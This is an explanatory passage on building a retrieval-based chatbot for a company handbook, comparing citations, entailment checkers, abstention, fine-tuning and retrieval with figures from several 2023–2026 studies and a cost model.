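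A missing citation can also be a warning sign. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after generating the answer and left out cases with a warning flag, which would remove the citation where a reader most needed it.

The software can also copy the relevant sentence from the handbook and display it beside the answer. The model can still choose the wrong sentence, but it can't change the words. In KARLA, from Crespin and colleagues, the software similarly inserts each value it retrieves from the database into the answer itself. Those values made up 22% of the tokens in one set of test texts. The model still writes the words around the values and could misdescribe them.

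### A second model as a checker

A company can have another model compare each claim with its cited passage before the customer sees the answer. The standard tool is an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment model could distinguish between claims made from memory and claims based on the passages. They measured how often it ranked a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Given only the cited passage, it scored 0.532, which is indistinguishable from guessing. On average, it rated the claims from memory as better supported. Three other entailment models did no better.

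Abbas and colleagues argue that such a check must fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That would be true in ordinary use, when memory and source often agree. But in this experiment the cited passage never contained the remembered value, so a simple text search would have found the mismatch. More likely, these small models are poor at noticing a changed number. A current leading model might do much better, but the company should test it on altered handbook pages before relying on it.

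A different method compares the answering model's probability for the disputed word with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average, which is still too low to act on. If 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, a method that caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest would flag 56 claims correctly and 276 incorrectly. About five in six warnings would be false.

For most purposes, the company needs to know only whether the page supports the answer, not whether the model used the page. If the model learned 14 days in training and the page also gives 14 days, the customer gets the right rule either way. Whether the model used the page matters once the page changes to 21 days, because an answer based on training would still be 14.

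Checkers that judge whole answers also vary in strictness. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models decide when to decline, used three models as judges. The judges ranked the tested systems almost identically, but the average accuracy scores they gave differed by up to 12.1 points. The company should therefore use the same judge when it compares two versions of its chatbot.

### Declining to answer

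Models differ widely in how readily they decline. *DeclineCraft* includes questions that it classes as unanswerable, and it also put these to models with no retrieved documents. These are some of the results, where the last column is the share attempted minus the share correct:

| Model family | Attempted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 97.7% | 19.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 15.5% | 79.0% |
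| Llama 3.3 | 82.3% | 12.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 15.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 gave the same number of correct answers, but GPT-5 gave little more than half as many wrong ones. A ranking by correct answers alone would put GPT-OSS first, although it guessed on nearly every question. For a refund chatbot, the last column matters more than the number of correct answers.

The prompt should give the model an exact reply to use so that it can easily decline to answer. Several prompts in *FutureBench* (2026) use "NOT_SUPPORTED", but some also include an instruction to prefer the model's own knowledge if the passages seem wrong. A company should leave that instruction out.

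The software can also make the decision separately. Joren and colleagues combined two signals: whether a small model judged the passages sufficient ($s$, which is 1 or 0), and how probable the answering model thought its own answer was ($c$). A logistic regression turns them into an estimated risk of a wrong answer,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 c)}}$$

where the $b$ values come from past questions with known answers. The system declines when the risk is above a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more customers without one.

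Adding the sufficiency signal raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2 to 10% in the better cases, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset, the gain was over five points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On 1,000 questions, that would be about 35 fewer wrong answers among the 700 it attempted. On a harder dataset, the signal did not improve accuracy for Gemma 27B.

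Joren and colleagues did not decline every question for which the passages were insufficient, because that would have lost many correct answers. A company with a strict policy can decline all such questions and pass those customers to staff. Even a 93% accurate judge would sometimes block a question that the handbook answers, so someone should review a sample of the declined questions.

### Training a model to use the supplied text

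The last option is to fine-tune the model to teach it a behavior instead of facts. Training it to decline is not enough on its own. When Joren and colleagues replaced some training answers with "I don't know", the models often got more questions right but still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

A better lesson needs documents that the model can't answer from memory. In September 2026, the AllSpark Team, in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), made them by altering public documents:

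1. Take real documents, such as court opinions, company filings and technical standards, and have a model change the names and numbers, renumber the sections and reorder the lists.
2. Generate questions about each altered document, with a list of requirements for a good answer.
3. Have a strong model answer each question twice, once with the document and once without.
4. Keep the question only if the answer with the document meets at least 60% of the requirements, the answer without it meets at most 30%, and the gap is at least 40 points.
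5. Train a smaller model on the reasoning and answers that used the document.

The alterations worked as intended. One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without being given a document, but scored nearly zero after the standard was rewritten.

The team trained a Qwen 3.6 model with 35 billion weights on 9,625 examples made from 3,515 documents. They tested it on CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks that require applying the contents of a long document. An answer counts only if it meets every requirement. The model's score rose from 13.7% to 22.8%, and further training that rewarded it for meeting the requirements raised it to 24.6%, about the same as a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights. In a smaller experiment, skipping the filter in step 4 lowered the score from 19.2% to 17.8%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on it.

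The trained model still failed three-quarters of the tasks. CL-bench also measures whether a model can use a document, not how often it contradicts the document or adds to it, so the company can't infer a hallucination rate from these scores. The training did little harm elsewhere. Accuracy on a closed-book trivia test fell from 20.9% to 18.7% after the first stage, and the second stage recovered most of the loss.

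Yu and colleagues trained models to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicts their memory. They left each model's weights unchanged and added a small adapter that processes the passage in a separate attention step, so the passage doesn't compete with the rest of the prompt. They trained the adapter first on ordinary questions and then on passages supporting false answers, with those false answers as the targets. Without the second stage, the models almost never followed a passage that contradicted their memory, even with the adapter.

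With the adapter, Qwen3 14B followed 84.6% of the false medical passages, up from 47.6% with ordinary retrieval, but Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 45.4% to 27.6%. On ordinary news questions, where the passage was correct, all of the Qwen models did worse with the adapter than with the passage in the prompt. Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 88.4%.

Training can also teach a model to continue from memory when a lookup fails. Crespin and colleagues did this deliberately with KARLA by replacing the results of a tenth of its training lookups with a failure signal. A company that adapts their method for its handbook should instead train the model to respond to the failure signal by saying that it doesn't know.

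## Choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval

According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default when a company wants a model to answer questions about its own documents. Researchers have tested this choice by asking a model the same questions without extra training, after training on the documents, and with the ability to search them. Retrieval usually did best, though some recent training methods have beaten it.

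### The first comparison on new events

Ovadia and colleagues ran one of the first of these tests in 2023, with their 910 questions about US events. They trained three models with about 7 billion weights on the relevant Wikipedia passages, first unchanged and then with ten paraphrases of each. They also let the trained and untrained models search the same passages:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on passages | Trained on paraphrases | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained on paraphrases, with retrieval |
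|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval added 39 points to Mistral's score, while the better fine-tuning method added 11. Fine-tuning on the unchanged passages left Llama 2 below 25%, the score expected from guessing.

However, the training was weak by current standards. Accuracy kept rising as Ovadia and colleagues added paraphrases, so ten were probably too few. Later methods generate hundreds or thousands of times as much text as the original documents contain. The test also suited retrieval unusually well. GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the collection, so one passage always contained the whole answer, whereas a customer's question about returning a toaster bought with a gift card may require several passages.

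Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons on exam questions in five subjects, but often by only a few points. The questions were not written from the searchable text. The retrieval scores use whichever number of passages, from one to five, worked best on the exam itself, which slightly inflates them.

With retrieval, all three models did worse after training than before. Perhaps training on plain text made them worse at using a passage in the prompt, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

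### When supervised fine-tuning came first

In January 2026, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with over 10,000 questions about events in 2024, each meant to require more than one fact. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% without further training, 32.0% after continued pre-training on articles about the events, and 65.4% with retrieval. But supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers raised its score to 81.3%. The four approaches ranked in the same order for two Llama 2 models.

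It is hard to tell from this result whether the company should turn its handbook into a quiz and train on that, because of how Yang and colleagues made their quiz. They cut the articles into chunks of 200 tokens and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each write two questions about every chunk. They then trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's. Two questions about the same short chunk will often concern the same fact, so the training could have taught the model many of the test answers. Training on questions is a legitimate way to teach facts, but it works only for facts that the questions cover.

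The trained model was also trained extensively on the test format. Yang and colleagues added a classification head, a layer that scores each of the four options, and trained the model to give the right option the highest score. A model trained this way can learn what right options tend to look like. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, a small model scored 61% on a machine-written exam without seeing the questions. A classification head also can't answer a customer's question, because customers don't supply four options to choose from.

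Results on Yang and colleagues' other dataset, a set of school science questions with eight answer options, suggest that practice mattered a lot. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's physics score from 35.4% to 80.6%. Pre-training data already covers most of that science, so new facts probably explain little of the gain.

The continued pre-training was also at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues put LoRA adapters on only two of the attention matrices in each layer, whereas Thinking Machines recommends putting them on every weight matrix.

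Two experiments would help separate the effects of knowledge and practice. One would train the model on questions about different material from the test. The other would give the retrieval system practice too, by training it on questions with passages in the prompt. Other researchers have run experiments similar to each.

### Separating practice from knowledge

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, trained models on equal parts of rewritten documents and generated questions with explained answers. In one experiment, the documents were about a collection of stories and articles, but the questions were about unrelated medical records. The model learned more about the collection from this mixture than from the same amount of rewritten documents alone, so practice answering questions helps even when it contains none of the tested facts. Questions about the collection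 itself helped more, so they also taught facts.

With this method, training beat retrieval in five of six comparisons:

| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
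| Financial filings | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

This is good evidence that retrieval does not always beat training. The search method was strong, as it found 128 chunks, reranked them and kept the best eight. But the retrieval-only models had not been trained on the task, so the comparison still somewhat favours training. Combining training with retrieval gave the best result in every row, which is probably the more useful finding for a company.

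Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion weights needs to train on 102 times as much text as the original documents contain, and one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much. For a 20,000-token handbook, that is about 2 million tokens for the larger model and 16 million for the smaller. They estimate that their most compute-intensive run, on 700 million tokens, would take 18.5 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, if the chip always worked at its top rated speed. A real run would take longer.

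### Training a model to work with retrieval

The best-known combined method is retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, or RAFT, which Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, compare to studying for an open-book exam. It prepares the training data as follows:

1. Take a question and the document that answers it.
2. Add several irrelevant documents, such as a search might return by mistake.
3. Have a strong model write an answer that reasons step by step and quotes the relevant sentences.
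4. For a share of the questions, leave out the right document but keep the right answer.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce these answers from the question and documents.

They tested it with Llama 2 7B on medical questions, Wikipedia questions that combine facts, and requests for code that uses three software libraries:

| Method | Medical | Wikipedia | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
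|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no training | 58.8% | 0.03% | 26.4% | 8.6% | 43.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7% | 6.4% | 61.1% | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then retrieval | 71.6% | 4.4% | 42.6% | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| RAFT | 73.3% | 35.3% | 74.0% | 85.0% | 86.9% |

Adding retrieval to the model with ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on four of the five tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model had not been trained to pick information out of documents. RAFT avoided the problem, although on the last two libraries it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning without documents. The very low scores in the first row are largely due to answers in the wrong style, so they are a poor basis for judging retrieval. GPT-3.5, a larger model, scored 41.5% on the Wikipedia questions with retrieval and no special training, higher than RAFT.

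Step 4 is wrong for the handbook because it trains the model to answer from memory when the search fails. The company should keep the examples where the search fails but change the answer to "The handbook does not say".

RAFT can also make a retrieval system worse. Bhushan and colleagues tested it against their own method, DKL. RAFT raised Mistral's accuracy with retrieval from 71.8% to 79.9% on an IBM manual but lowered it from 50.4% to 43.2% on ten general articles. PA-RAG, a similar method that trains on several answers to each question, lowered it to 38.8%. The generated training questions covered some topics far more than others. One article discussed short-term and long-term risks from AI, but most of the questions were about the short-term ones. Models trained on these questions tended to describe short-term risks when asked about long-term ones, even with the right passage in the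 prompt. Similarly, a company that generates 40 questions about refunds and one about exchanges might get a chatbot that gives the refund period for both.

DKL, which trains mainly on the documents themselves, improved on plain retrieval in both cases. With a Llama model on the same manual, however, it scored 80.2%, lower than PA-RAG's 82.8%.

### Dividing text between training and retrieval

A developer who trains a model from scratch faces a broader version of this choice, since any text can go into the training data, the searchable store or both. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They paired the models with searchable stores of up to 20 billion tokens, filled with either new text or text from the training data.

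For the three largest models, retrieving from text they had already trained on gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of retrieving from new text. Retrieval evidently helps a model use information from its training text, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they can't readily recall. Even a model trained on the handbook should therefore do better with the relevant page in its prompt.

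They describe the benefit of retrieval with the formula

$$L = P - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

$L$ is the loss with retrieval and $P$ is the same model's loss without it. The model has $n$ billion weights, the store holds $r$ billion tokens, and $s$ is the number of training tokens per weight, divided by 10. The other letters are constants fitted to each test. If $\delta$ is positive, smaller models gain more from retrieval, and if $\zeta$ is positive, models trained on fewer tokens per weight gain more.

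Both were positive on seven of nine tests when $L$ measured how improbable the right answer was under the model. When Singh and colleagues used the error rate on multiple-choice questions instead, both were negative on all six tests, so larger and better-trained models gained more from retrieval. These results can both hold because a passage might raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 5% in a small model while raising a wrong answer to 10%, and the model would still answer incorrectly. Customers care about accuracy, and on that measure these tests show no sign that retrieval matters less as models improve.

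The gains also levelled off early. A store with one token per weight typically gave 91% of the largest benefit. But that figure comes from general web text and general questions. For the handbook, having the right page in the store matters much more than the store's size.

### The age and size of the tested models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small, old or both. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 date from 2023, and leading models now have more than a hundred times as many weights. Han and colleagues' larger models needed less text to learn the same material, so a frontier model might learn a handbook more easily. Newer models also follow supplied passages more readily. Both methods have therefore probably improved, but we can't tell from these tests which has improved more.

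*FineTuneBench* (2024) tested the fine-tuning services for five commercial models that were among the leading ones at the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After training on updated facts, such as revised medical guidelines, the models correctly answered only 19% of questions that went beyond the training examples. The Gemini models learned almost nothing. These services give customers little control over the training, so the poor results may be due as much to the services as to the models.

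Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, tested GPT-4o and Llama models with up to 70 billion weights on BMW's car manuals and internal reports of vehicle faults. Retrieval consistently beat supervised fine-tuning. However, the training questions and answers for the manuals contained only about twice as many tokens as the manuals themselves, far less than Han and colleagues found necessary.

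Some companies are losing the option to fine-tune. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that organizations new to its self-serve fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and that existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned stop working when OpenAI retires the base model, while a handbook stored for retrieval can still be used with later models.

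### What each method costs

Retrieval costs more for each question because the model has to process the retrieved text. Sturm and colleagues argue that the price of an answer should also include the human work it causes. If $G$ is the cost of generating an answer, $V$ the cost of having someone check it, $H$ the cost of having someone answer the question by hand, $S$ the share of answers that are right, and $R$ the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one, then the expected cost is

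$$C = \frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1 - R(1-S)}$$

They set $V$ at 10 cents and $H$ at a dollar. If users try again half the time, a fine-tuned model that costs 1 cent per answer and is right 60% of the time has an expected cost of 39 cents, while a retrieval system that costs 2 cents per answer and is right 90% of the time has an expected cost of 18 cents. On BMW's fault reports, an unadapted model had an expected cost of $1.43, which is more than the cost of doing the work by hand.

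The formula assumes that the user notices every wrong answer, but a customer who reads "30 days" will usually believe it. If a wrong refund promise costs the company $20 on average, each percentage point of accuracy saves 20 cents per question, far more than generating an answer costs with either method.

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), answers from two small OpenAI models cost about 0.45 cents each on average with retrieval and 11.8 cents with whole documents in the prompt. The difference would be smaller for the handbook, which is only about eight times as long as ten retrieved chunks.

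At 0.45 cents each, 10,000 questions cost the company $45 a month. Switching to a fine-tuned model with no retrieval would save that much only if the new model ran for free. Testing a frontier model on all of Calderon and colleagues' facts cost about $500, so one such test after an update would use up 11 months of even the maximum savings. With retrieval, the company also has to test its chatbot after a change, but it can limit most of the testing to questions about the changed page.

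### Choosing for a particular piece of knowledge

The company should make this choice separately for each kind of thing it wants the model to learn. The questions below are in order, because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary:

1. **Is it a fact or a way of working?** Fine-tuning suits tone, format and skills, if a prompt isn't enough. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trained a small model to ask clarifying questions in a retrieval system. The skill carried over to banking and telecommunications, which were not in its training data.
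2. **Might someone have to delete it?** If so, it belongs in a document store and should never go into training data.
3. **Does the reader need a source?** If so, use retrieval, because a model answering from its weights has no page to point to.
4. **How often does it change?** Use retrieval if it changes more often than the company can train and test a model.
5. **What does each update cost?** Include generating the text, training, testing, and repeating all of it when the company changes models.
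6. **Does retrieval still fail after the company has improved the search?** Only then is it worth adding training, and the company should keep the retrieval.

Researchers disagree about how risky repeated training is, which matters for the fourth question. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) cites several studies in which successive updates damaged what models already knew. But *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models on text from after their original training data ended, and five of them also improved on questions about earlier events. New web text repeats much old material, which probably protects what the model knows, whereas a new handbook repeats only the company's own rules. The result therefore supports training for broad, slowly changing knowledge, such as an industry's vocabulary, more than for a list of rules.

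For the sixth question, there is a little evidence that training helps when an answer depends on many documents together. *CRMA* (2026) describes a small pilot that compared a model with 1.1 billion weights, fine-tuned on personal notes, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could search the same notes. In one collection, the small model won all ten comparisons on questions that required inference. But Gemini received only three passages per question, so giving it more of the notes might have worked as well as fine-tuning.

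The procedure gives these results for the handbook:

| Item | What decides it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day refund period | It has already changed once, and customers need to see the source | Retrieval |
| 26-month repair rule | Customers need to see the source | Retrieval |
| Former employee's details | Deletion | Remove them from the store and all training data |
| Polite tone, and a fixed reply when the handbook has no answer | They are ways of working | A prompt first, then fine-tuning if necessary |
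| Product names and staff abbreviations | They change slowly and affect many questions | A glossary in the prompt, then training if tests still show errors |

All of this assumes a version of the model that never trained on last year's handbook.

If the chatbot still misreads passages the search found, the simplest thing to try is a stronger model. If that doesn't work, the company could use RAFT with the changed fourth step, a balanced set of questions, and altered figures in the training documents, so that the model learns to read the refund period from the page instead of memorizing it.
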